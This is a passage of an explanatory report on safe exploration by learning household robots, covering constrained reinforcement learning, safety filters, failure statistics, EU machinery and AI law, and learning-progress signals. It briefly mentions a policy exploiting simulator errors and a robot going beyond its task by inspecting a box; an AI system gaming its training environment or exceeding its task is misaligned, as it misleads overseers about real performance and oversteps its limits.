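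$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\, c_t\Big]\le \xi$$

where *c* is the cost, γ_c is its discount factor and ξ is the budget. For the cleaning robot, the cost could be 1 for each broken vase and the budget 1/300 per run.

Without discounting, the robot could meet this budget by breaking one vase every 300 runs, or by breaking ten vases in a single run out of 3,000. Discounting loosens the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, a vase broken on the fourteenth move counts as only about half a vase.

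Owners may care more about the probability that anything breaks. This probability cannot be higher than the expected number of breakages, so an undiscounted budget limits it too. On the route with ten risky steps, the expected number is 0.25 per run and the probability is 0.22. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relationship to design a cost that is positive for each unsafe step and very slightly negative for each safe one. A policy that meets the resulting budget also meets a chosen limit on the probability of failure, apart from an error that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1.

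The main weakness for a household is that the budget usually applies to the finished policy, not to training. A common method subtracts a penalty for errors from the reward, and increases the penalty while the robot exceeds its budget. The robot therefore breaks vases during training and learns from the penalties. Wachi and colleagues also describe stricter limits that the robot must satisfy at every step, even during training. Researchers have proposed these limits for planetary exploration and medical treatment.

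### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the ability to return. They compare it to skiing, where a careful skier avoids valleys that have no lift. An exploration policy π_o is safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{reach home } s_0 \,\big|\, \text{follow } \pi_o \text{ until recalled, then } \pi_r\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

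The probability accounts for the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings, so the same return policy has to work across the possible worlds. If the way back is on the left in one world and on the right in another, a robot that doesn't know which world it is in may not get home, even though a way back exists in both.

Checking this condition exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel replaced it with a stricter one that a computer can check. They then simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down steep slopes but couldn't climb back up. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

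| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that judged safety from its average estimate of the terrain, ignoring the uncertainty, did as badly. These results show that a restricted robot doesn't always learn less. In this case, the limit helped because failure would have ended the learning. A cleaning robot can keep learning after it breaks a vase, so protecting the vase may not help it learn more.

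The definition also protects only what the designer includes in the home state. A robot that has broken a vase can still drive back to its starting position, so the condition rules out the breakage only if the home state also includes the intact vase.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the robot's ability to return with a cautious way of expanding the safe area. The robot still has to start from places that its designers know to be safe, and from there it estimates the safety of nearby places before entering them.

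### Filters that override the robot

A safety filter sits between the learned policy and the motors. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe its three parts: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, and a rule for overriding the proposal. The simplest rule is

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if the monitor accepts } a_{\text{task}}\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

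where *a*_task is the learned policy's action and π_safe is the fallback. Another type of filter looks for the action closest to the original one that still satisfies the safety condition.

The monitor has to look ahead, because a collision can become unavoidable before the robot hits anything. In one of the tutorial's examples, a small car travels at up to 1.5 metres per second and brakes at no more than 1 metre per second squared. From top speed, it needs about 1.1 metres to slow to its minimum speed, so a filter that intervenes only when the car is 50 centimetres from a wall acts too late. The filter therefore keeps the robot in a set of states from which some sequence of actions can keep it safe indefinitely. If the robot starts in this set and the filter replaces every action that fails a valid check, the robot never leaves it.

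Computing this set is difficult. One standard method divides every dimension of the robot's state into a grid. With 50 points per dimension, the car's five dimensions need about 300 million points. A seven-jointed arm has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need about 6 × 10²³ points. Designers of such robots have to use approximations, which can weaken the guarantee.

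*Physical AI* adds that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the robot's state, corrections the robot can carry out, and a fallback if the calculation fails. If the car's camera image is a tenth of a second old, the car may already be 15 centimetres further on.

The fallback also affects how much the robot can learn. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) points out that a weak fallback forces the filter to intervene often and confines behaviour to a smaller set of states. If a robot's only fallback is to brake, the filter has to keep it away from places it could explore if it could also steer around obstacles.

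*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that small corrections were no better for learning than large ones in its own task. Backing away after an override preserved much more task success than holding still. The smallest corrections left considerably more danger without measurably improving success, probably because they kept the robot close to the hazard.

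For the cleaning robot, a filter could block the move into the vase from each of the four neighbouring cells. The robot could then explore everywhere else as before, but somebody has to give the filter the vase's location.

### Learning where failure begins

A robot can also learn the safety limit. In *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), Heim, von Rohr and colleagues call a state *viable* if the robot can avoid failure forever from there. Their safety measure Λ(*s*) counts the actions in state *s* that lead to a viable state. On the cleaning robot's grid, it would be 4 in the middle of an empty floor, 3 beside a vase, and 2 between two vases. A low number means the robot has little room for error.

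The robot does not need a model to learn this measure. After each action, it updates its estimate of how safe the action was:

$$\Lambda_Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the action failed}\\ \Lambda(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The learner gets definite information only from failures. The warning from each failure then spreads backwards to earlier states, much as value does in Q-learning. To limit the damage from failures, Heim and colleagues used an optimistic estimate for learning and a cautious one for choosing what to try next.

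In a simulation of a hovering spaceship, the method came close to the correct measure after 250 tries, about 20 of which (8%) ended in a crash. A simulated running robot failed at the same rate, on about 40 of 500 tries. Where the measure fell gradually, the runner could infer the edge of safety with few or no failures, but it needed many more where the edge was abrupt. A robot driving near a vase likely faces an abrupt edge, since driving feels the same until contact. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for robots whose failures are costly but not critical.

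### Failure counts on real robots

Older studies tested safe exploration mainly in simulation, but researchers have recently counted failures while training physical arms. Shithil and Liu (2026) trained an arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a circuit board. Their method, *SEVI*, estimates the risk of each proposed action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer.

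Each method had three training sessions of three hours, and these are the averages per session:

| Method | Unsafe events | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery based on an older risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery based on SEVI's risk estimate alone | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Something unsafe happened about every three minutes without a filter and every twelve minutes with SEVI. The two filters that considered only risk ended with slightly lower success rates than no filter, although the differences are within the variation between sessions. SEVI ended with the highest success rate. All three filters used the same recovery policy, so SEVI's advantage came from when it took over. In one representative run, SEVI reached 84% success after 175 minutes, compared with 69% for the older risk estimate.

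People helped the robot by supplying 50 demonstrations of the task and 200 of how to recover from near-failures. The researchers also used 50 failed attempts to set SEVI's thresholds, and the count of 15 unsafe events excludes these attempts. Shithil and Liu do not claim that SEVI is guaranteed to prevent unsafe events, and its risk estimates were less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In a separate test, SEVI detected 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects and moved the cables. A filter that caught 82% of the cleaning robot's moves into vases would reduce the runs with a breakage from 67 to about 13, while one that caught 57% would reduce them to about 31.

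*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to three tasks: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball towards a target. The system predicts the next few steps and switches to a recovery policy if the prediction includes a failure that would need human help. Over 50 training episodes per task, it reduced these failures by 73.1% on average.

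Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3% on average, which sounds as if safety cost nothing. But their scores show that this figure compares the robot with its own performance before training:

| Task | Without failure avoidance | With failure avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile object | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

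By the same measure, the unprotected robot improved by about 15%. The protected robot finished ahead on two tasks, but it had also started ahead on both. The scores vary too much to tell whether protection slowed learning.

Li and colleagues also had to collect failures in advance. They spent 30 to 60 minutes per task operating the robot by hand, partly to steer it into the kinds of failure they expected. In a simulated task with a fragile vase, the protected robot still hit the vase in about 1,900 episodes over a million training steps. These methods can make failures much rarer, but the remaining rate would still be far too high for anything that could injure someone.

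### Where else the knowledge can come from

Simulation is the most obvious alternative, because breaking a simulated vase does no damage. But a policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, reports a behaviour that earned high rewards in simulation but that the real robot could not reproduce. A safety limit learned in the same simulator could be wrong for the same reason.

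A model based on earlier experience can let a robot explore cautiously before it attempts a risky task. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), Lew, Sharma and colleagues consider a spacecraft carrying an unfamiliar payload. The spacecraft first makes safe movements to learn how the payload affects it, and sets off only when it can reach its goal safely. The probability of satisfying every constraint throughout the whole journey must be at least 1 − δ. This is much stricter than applying the same limit to each step separately, since a 1% risk per step becomes a 63% risk over 100 independent steps. The guarantee depends on a starting region and a controller that the designers know to be safe, and on data from similar systems. For a home robot, the manufacturer may have good data on the motors but none on a particular family's furniture.

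*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a single demonstration with simple geometric safety rules, and the robot replays successful parts of the demonstration when it gets stuck. A successful demonstration shows a robot what works but gives it little information about where danger begins, so Li and colleagues had to stage failures as well.

Recovery policies work only in situations they can handle. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced falls in simulation, including for a model of a four-legged robot, but it relies on a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can itself fail. A person can also take over to keep the robot safe, but then has to watch it constantly.

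Soft bodies and limits on force make failures less harmful, but not less frequent. A soft arm may be much safer to bump into, but it can still knock over a vase or spill hot coffee. Designers can also make a robot sturdy enough to survive random exploration, which *The Open Ant* treats as a requirement for current algorithms. Even so, the Ant gradually wore holes in its feet as it learned.

Robots controlled by language-model agents can learn more from each accident. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), one robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning. From then on, the agent checked the area the base would sweep in every movement. The cleaning robot would have corrected a single table entry after such a collision. A general rule can prevent many later accidents, but this robot learned it only after hitting the cabinet.

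### A second hidden decision-maker

A filter can make a learning robot safer but harder to understand. Suppose the cleaning robot approaches a vase and suddenly turns away. Its policy may have learned to avoid the vase, or the filter may have overridden an action that would have hit it. The owner cannot tell from the movement which happened.

Shithil and Liu report repeated switching between the task and recovery policies early in training, and Wang and colleagues warn that a filter that switches abruptly can cause erratic motion. People would probably mistake this for a fault, but these researchers did not ask observers what they thought.

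A filter also removes evidence about the policy. Without one, repeated collisions help the owner tell a bad policy from a good one that makes occasional random moves. With a perfect filter, the robot never hits the vase under either policy. But the filter would have to override the bad policy 37 times as often as the good one, so a robot that reported its overrides could give the owner the same evidence without any collisions.

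Feedback also becomes harder to give. If the owner praises the robot for turning away, the software may credit either the policy's original choice or the filter's replacement. SEVI stores the action the robot carried out, which at least matches what an observer saw. If another system stored the blocked action instead, the praise would encourage the robot to drive at the vase.

People who see fewer errors may also become less aware of what the robot cannot do. This is a conjecture, but Violette and colleagues' finding that 95% of viewers bet on the robot after a few successes makes it plausible, though those viewers watched a robot without a filter. Confidence in a filtered robot may be justified as long as the filter works, but it is dangerous when conditions change. If the owner lends the cleaning robot to a friend, the filter may lack the locations of the friend's vases, and after months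 without an accident the owner may not think to warn anyone.

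## What law and technical standards require of machines that keep learning

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell learning machines in the European Union will have to limit what those machines can learn to do. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, requires this of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that reach the market from that date. It replaces a 2006 directive, and shops can keep selling machines that reached the market earlier under that directive.

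The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate among AI practitioners and lawyers about what the term covers. Under any plausible reading, it should cover a robot that keeps updating its policy in somebody's home. The difficult case is a robot that learned in the factory and no longer changes.

### Limits on exploration

Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements. These matter most for a robot that explores:

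| Requirement | Consequence for an exploring robot |
|---|---|
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space | It can explore only within limits that the manufacturer defines |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even in the learning phase | Learning must not weaken the safety limits |
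| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe | Learning must never put the robot beyond correction |
| Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must last a year | An authority can check how a safety filter decided |
| Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, such as what it will do and why | The robot may have to announce an experiment before trying it |

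A machine's movement space is fairly easy to define, but its task is harder. *Mähroboter*, a guide to the new rules for robot mowers in the Austrian newspaper Heute, explains that a mower that learns as it works must not start mowing the pavement as well. When the robot Kuri looked into a box that nobody had asked about, it stayed in the room but arguably went beyond its task. A manufacturer could define the task as "fetching things and learning where they are", but then the limit would rule out very little.

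The ban on hazardous changes would be hard to apply to every update of a Q-value, because nobody can check in advance what each one might lead the robot to do. The simplest way to comply is to keep the safety limits outside the part of the robot that learns, as a fixed filter does. The Regulation also requires an independent body to assess, before sale, any system with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A robot whose filter kept learning would need this assessment, but one with a learned policy and a fixed filter would probably avoid it, which gives manufacturers another reason to choose a fixed filter.

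A filter such as the Blocker, which learns from a person and then stops changing, is a borderline case. In *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG interprets the provision as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions, which would include the Blocker. But the Regulation's wording also requires self-evolving behaviour, and a network that has stopped learning arguably has none.

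The requirement that people can correct the machine does not specify who must be able to do so or what a correction must change. Restoring an earlier policy might count as a correction, and so might steering the robot away by hand. Most machines also need an emergency stop, and releasing it must not restart the machine. These requirements do not specify what a robot learns from being stopped, so manufacturers can apparently decide that, provided that their choice creates no hazard.

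The Regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that involves lengthy concentration. HIL-SERL operators must concentrate in this way, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify a home robot that needed the same supervision. A person supervising an autonomous mobile machine remotely may only stop it, start it or move it to safety. This supervision is for preventing accidents, so a manufacturer who wants owners to teach the robot from a distance would need a separate channel.

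### What people can find out

The duty to communicate planned actions comes closest to requiring transparency, but it covers only what the robot is going to do. The robot does not have to show how far its learning has progressed or explain a collision afterwards. The duty appears among ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The robot must respond "adequately and appropriately" to people in general, but it must explain its planned actions only to operators. An owner who operates, cleans or moves the robot is an operator, but a visiting child usually is not.

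The safety records, which must be kept for a year, are also of little use to an owner. Manufacturers must keep them exclusively to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The records also cover only the safety system. If a filter accepted a move into a vase because it had no information about the vase, the record might show that the filter accepted the move but not whether the policy had chosen it at random.

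An engineer would need to switch exploration off to settle that question. Automated machinery must have a connection for fault-finding equipment, and users must be able to test safety functions where applicable. Neither provision clearly requires the manufacturer to include a switch that turns exploration off.

### The AI Act, postponed and moved

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires them to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires instructions that explain a system's abilities and limits, including any changes the provider has planned. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it.

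Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A robot that stays out of the bedroom because its owner used to lead it away may be in such a loop, since it no longer collects the experience that could correct what it learned. The Act does not specify how developers should detect these loops.

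None of these articles applies to robots yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect all four articles, along with rules on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by the same date.

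Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this as a two-year limbo. It describes a forklift driver whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The AI Act's fuller duties will be missing for a while, as the article says, but its claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far. The regulation's requirements on self-evolving behaviour start in January 2027 and include records of safety decisions, so the driver's main difficulty would be getting access to those records.

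Home users may gain less than workers from the AI Act's provisions. The information required by Article 13 is for "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. When the Commission adapts the article for machinery, it will have to decide whether the owner of a home robot should receive the same information as a warehouse operator.

### What the standards add

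The most detailed scheme for transparency is IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot can therefore score well for accident investigators and badly for the general public. The standard can be used to specify and measure transparency, but whoever applies it chooses the level.

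For users, level 1 is roughly a good manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 3 would help the owner of the vase more than anything in the Machinery Regulation, since the robot's answer, "I was trying a random move", could be complete and correct.

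Level 4 is harder for a robot that is still learning. If asked what it would do beside a vase, the cleaning robot would have to answer that it would drive past but hit the vase about once in forty passes. That answer could be wrong after the next update. The standard also has no separate group for people who teach a robot.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets safety requirements for industrial robots in ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025 and excludes consumer products. Its standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, published in 2014, requires that wrong autonomous decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. A laboratory can test this only for the policy the robot has during the test. Neither standard sets out a procedure for re-testing behaviour that a robot learns after certification.

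Newer standards are being published slowly. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a guide that examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which ISO had published at the time. The Commission's guidance is also late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, experts approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Manufacturers may therefore have to interpret the new requirements themselves when they take effect.

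### A household robot breaks a vase

If a robot bought in February 2027 continues exploring at home and breaks a vase, the manufacturer's duties depend first on what kind of product the robot is. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. An example in the recitals is a washing machine with Wi-Fi.

A cleaning robot with Wi-Fi seems to be a household appliance in this sense, so none of the requirements in the table would apply to it. The two directives date from 2014 and contain no rules for machines that learn. The EU's general consumer product safety law lists learning functions among the factors to consider in judging whether a product is safe, but it only fills gaps left by more specific laws. The humanoid that Broekens and Chetouani imagined fetching and carrying things around the house is harder to classify.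 It does housework but is much less like a washing machine, so a manufacturer would be wise to treat it as machinery.

If a humanoid robot counts as machinery, its manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves, and must do so before sale. The manufacturer must also define the robot's task and movement space, make it possible to correct the robot, and describe the remaining risks in instructions that an ordinary buyer can understand. A "substantial modification" would require a new assessment, but the term covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it excludes planned learning. The owner must be able to stop the robot and, where relevant, find out what it is about to do and why.

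Probably none of this protects the vase. The Regulation aims to protect property "where appropriate", but Annex III defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Broken glass on a floor where a toddler plays could cause injury, but a vase that breaks in an empty room injures nobody. The robot may face a stricter rule for dropping the vase than for driving into it, because one requirement is that nothing the machine holds may fall. That requirement also applies only if there is a corresponding hazard.

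The Digital Omnibus defines a safety component in the AI Act as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety. The Act's rules still apply directly to radio equipment, so the Wi-Fi cleaning robot could in principle have to meet them from August 2028. The humanoid would follow the amended Machinery Regulation.

A robot that breaks a vase while exploring has not malfunctioned in the engineering sense. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count incorrect outputs, drift and timing errors as possible failures. Whether an exploratory move is incorrect depends on whether it is judged against a safe route or the designers' intentions. A safe route seems the more sensible standard for a safety law, because judging by intentions would exempt the behaviour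 that broke the vase. Even if the move counts as a failure, the AI Act treats the component as high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment, and the Commission expects many smart home appliances to fall outside that category.

The owner's best chance of compensation is probably the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* notes that the directive treats software and AI as products and that member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers damage to private property and applies to products that reach the market after that date. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

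The owner still has to show that the robot was defective, which means less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might find that buyers should expect a learning robot to knock over a cup occasionally, or that no robot should practise around valuables without a warning. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, but it is unclear how this power fits with the Machinery Regulation's rule that safety records exist only to show compliance to authorities.

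In the United Kingdom, the requirements can depend on where the robot is sold. A document from the Northern Ireland Assembly explains that the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangement for trade there, as does the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends it. The AI requirements that the Commission adds under machinery law should therefore apply to a humanoid in Belfast. Great Britain has to decide separately how to respond to the Regulation, and Gowling WLG reports that in February 2026 the government signalled significant changes. The revised EU directive on compensation sets no minimum for property damage, but Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows no claim for damage of £275 or less, so the owner of a £200 vase broken by a robot in London would need another legal basis for a claim.

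## Signals that show how the learning is going

The Machinery Regulation will require some robots to communicate what they are about to do, but not how their learning is going. While working, a robot could show its learning progress through its face, gaze, movements or a few spoken words. An owner who finds a new robot circling the bedroom could then tell whether it was learning or stuck, without reading a log or listening to constant explanations.

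Broekens and Chetouani point out that an infant's expressions help a parent understand, without language, how the infant's learning is going. They want robots to use expressions in the same way, provided that the expressions come from the learning algorithm. A robot programmed to look frustrated whenever it bumps into a wall would look equally frustrated whether or not it had learned anything from the bump.

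### Joy, distress, hope and fear

The quantity that Broekens and Chetouani want robots to express is the TD error, the gap between the Q-value before an action and the new estimate after it. The idea comes from a theory of emotion in general. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argues that all emotions, in animals as well as machines, are manifestations of such errors. Four of them are simple enough to display, and the cleaning robot can illustrate them if its Q-values are still zero:

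| Emotion | TD error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Positive, from something that has just happened | The robot reaches the exit (+1) |
| Distress | Negative, from something that has just happened | It breaks a vase (−1) |
| Hope | Positive, from something it imagines | It predicts that a move will take it to uncleaned dirt (+0.5) |
| Fear | Negative, from something it imagines | It predicts that a move will break a vase (−1) |

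Hope and fear require a model that predicts where each action leads. The cleaning robot has only a table of Q-values, so it could show joy and distress but not hope or fear. Broekens illustrates the difference with his six-year-old son, who climbed some rocks without fear, and his wife, who was afraid when she held the boy at the edge of a ravine. The rocks were more dangerous, but only she could imagine the boy falling. In a simulation that Broekens and Chetouani describe, an agent learned to walk along a slippery slope beside a cliff. Its simulated fear increased when it looked ahead more, when it was closer to the edge, and when it imagined itself acting more randomly.

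Broekens defines emotion narrowly, as a positive or negative reaction to a real or imagined event that changes future behaviour. He excludes pain and hunger, which help determine the reward, and surprise, which is neither good nor bad in itself. Psychologists may well dispute this definition, but a robot's smile is useful if people draw the right conclusions from it, even if human joy has nothing to do with TD errors.

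People may draw the wrong conclusions from these signals, though. Broekens and Chetouani acknowledge that joy may be the wrong expression for learning that is going well, and that a long run of negative errors might be better shown as frustration than as distress. They also expect people who see a robot show fear to assume that it will respond to the danger. If the fear is only a display, the robot may still drive into the vase.

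Another problem is that the strength of the expression depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplied all the cleaning robot's rewards by ten, the robot would learn the same behaviour, but its TD errors would be ten times as large and it would look ten times as happy. Broekens avoided this in earlier work by rescaling the errors before showing them on a simple face.

Even a well-chosen expression does not show whether the robot was exploring. When the cleaning robot first hits a vase through a random move, its TD error is −1. The robot in the corridor example hit its first vase on the route it rated highest, and its TD error was also −1. The two robots would look equally distressed, although only the first was exploring.

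Distress shows that the robot has registered a loss and is lowering its estimate, which is useful to know. If the designer had forgotten the penalty for breaking vases, the robot would smash one without showing distress, and the owner would have good reason to report the fault to the manufacturer.

### Why the signals fade

Each time the cleaning robot reaches the exit by the same last move, it corrects a tenth of its error. Its joy signal therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, and falls below 0.1 on the twenty-third arrival. Broekens and Chetouani show the same decline in a simulated robot learning a ten-by-ten maze, and compare it to the way people stop laughing at a joke they have heard many times.

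A calm robot is therefore one whose experiences match its expectations. It may have mastered the task, or it may have settled on a poor route and stopped discovering anything better. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a teacher should consider the signal together with the robot's behaviour. Once the signal has faded, there is little left to teach a robot that behaves well, but one that behaves badly needs help. The owner of the bedroom robot would leave it alone while the signal is strong and step in if it keeps circling without a signal.

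This advice works only if results are predictable. Suppose a drawer sticks at random on half of the robot's attempts, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for opening it and 0 for failing. The Q-value settles at around 0.5, so each success produces an error of about +0.5 and each failure one of about −0.5. The robot would keep switching between showing joy and showing distress for as long as it used the drawer, even though it had nothing left to learn about it. A curious robot in front of a noisy television would also keep producing errors, and an owner who followed the advice would leave it there.

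Fear fades in the same way. Broekens notes that once the robot's estimates fully include a future loss, imagining that loss no longer produces an error. A robot that has learned exactly how bad it is to hit a vase would therefore pass close to one without showing fear. The lack of fear is justified if the robot steers well, but a guest could easily conclude that it hasn't noticed the vase.

### The Insight signal

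Hilpert and colleagues designed a different signal for observers who think that a failing or exploring robot is not learning at all. They named it Insight, after the "aha" moment when a person suddenly sees a solution. It shows how much the robot has recently had to correct its estimates, regardless of whether the news was good or bad:

$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\delta_{t-i}\right|$$

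Here δ is the TD error, the vertical bars remove its sign, and *N* is the number of recent steps averaged. Averaging keeps a single large error visible for several steps, since an observer might otherwise miss it.

In the simulation, *N* was 5. If the cleaning robot breaks its first vase and the other four errors are zero, Insight is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2. It stays at 0.2 for five steps and then returns to zero. In the corridor example, the three vases would produce peaks of 0.2, 0.18 and 0.16 if all other errors were zero. The falling peaks would give an observer who saw the robot repeat its mistake some evidence that it was learning.

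Reaching the exit for the first time also produces an error of size 1, so it counts as much as the broken vase. Hilpert and colleagues chose this because a teacher needs to know how much the robot is learning, and it can learn as much from a disappointment as from a success. However, a signal that is neither positive nor negative is closer to surprise than to an emotion by Broekens's definition. Distress would probably serve a bystander better, since a bystander mainly wants to know whether something has gone wrong.

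The five-step window suits a grid but would be far too short for many real robots. On a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, five steps last about a sixth of a second. A two-second window would need about 60 steps, and a single error of 1 would then raise the average by only 0.017, so the designer would also have to amplify the signal. Hilpert and colleagues expect physical tasks to need longer windows and leave the exact length to future studies with people.

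### What the simulation found

Hilpert and colleagues trained the simulated cleaning robot five times, for 300 runs each. Early on, Insight jumped in proportion to the size of every reward or penalty. It peaked before the robot was visibly collecting more reward.

From about step 2,500, the robot's rewards levelled off, but Insight continued in gradually shrinking waves. The robot was now following the same successful route each time, and the peak in Insight moved back along that route from the exit towards the start as value spread from later moves to earlier ones. Even moves across bare floor produced some Insight. Someone watching only the robot's movements would have thought it had finished learning.

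In the last 100 runs, the signal had almost disappeared except near the vases, which also produced by far the highest average Insight of anything in the room. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma-like" response. They explain that the robot learns to avoid vases, so it rarely has the repeated encounters that would make the signal fade.

A large TD error means that the Q-value for that move is still far from correct. It therefore shows how little the robot has learned about that move, not that it remembers the accident as especially traumatic, as they also suggest. A robot that avoids a vase may never correct most of the sixteen table entries for hitting it, so hitting it in one of those ways can still produce a large error. If it had learned all sixteen thoroughly, another collision would produce hardly any error.

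These results show that the signal follows the learning of a working robot. Hilpert and colleagues also suggest that an observer could use it to tell whether a robot is stuck, consolidating what it knows or malfunctioning. To test that, they would have to simulate stuck and faulty robots too and check that the signal looks different.

Most importantly, the researchers did not test the signal with users, so nobody yet knows whether people would understand it or whether it would stop them from interrupting a robot too early. The researchers also have not decided how a robot should express Insight, and a glowing light might work very differently from a change in facial expression.

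### Can people read a learning robot's signals?

Researchers have tested other signals on people. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, 23 people taught iCub, a humanoid robot, to point at balls in a particular order. They used a joystick to give feedback between −100 and +100. In one session, the robot only pointed. In the other, its face reacted to the TD error, it looked at a ball before pointing at it, and when it was uncertain, its hand first hovered in the air.

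When the robot only pointed, people typically began their feedback halfway through the movement. When it also used its gaze, they began while it was looking at the ball, before it pointed, so they had clearly understood what it was going to do next. They also rated the expressive robot as more likeable, more lifelike and more capable of joy. The paper concludes that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent, but these results mostly concern whether people understood the robot's intentions and how appealing they found it. A person can predict that a robot will point at the third ball without knowing how well it has learned the order.

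People also gave negative feedback while the robot's hand was hovering, before the robot had chosen anything. They may have wanted to help or warn it. This is a serious problem if the robot treats all feedback as reward, because it could be punished for showing its uncertainty.

*Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, by Matarese, Sciutti and Rea, gives a fuller account of the iCub work. It reports that teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive. Movements revealed the robot's internal state more effectively than facial expressions did, and gaze was especially good at showing what it would do next. But people sometimes mistook the uncertain movements for a different action. The researchers also identified a reliable period for collecting feedback, so a robot could ignore joystick input while it hesitates.

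A signal that people misunderstand can be worse than no signal. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes a pilot study in which nine people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise pairs of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one. Simon learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error. With seven of the nine people, it used gestures to ask for the example that would help it most. If it pointed at the lower shape, looked towards the small circles and lit its ears red, it was asking the teacher to put a small red circle there.

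Five of the seven did not understand these requests, and red ears, for example, could be taken for anger. The groups performed as follows:

| Teachers | Number | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the gestures | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no such gestures | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misunderstood the gestures | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

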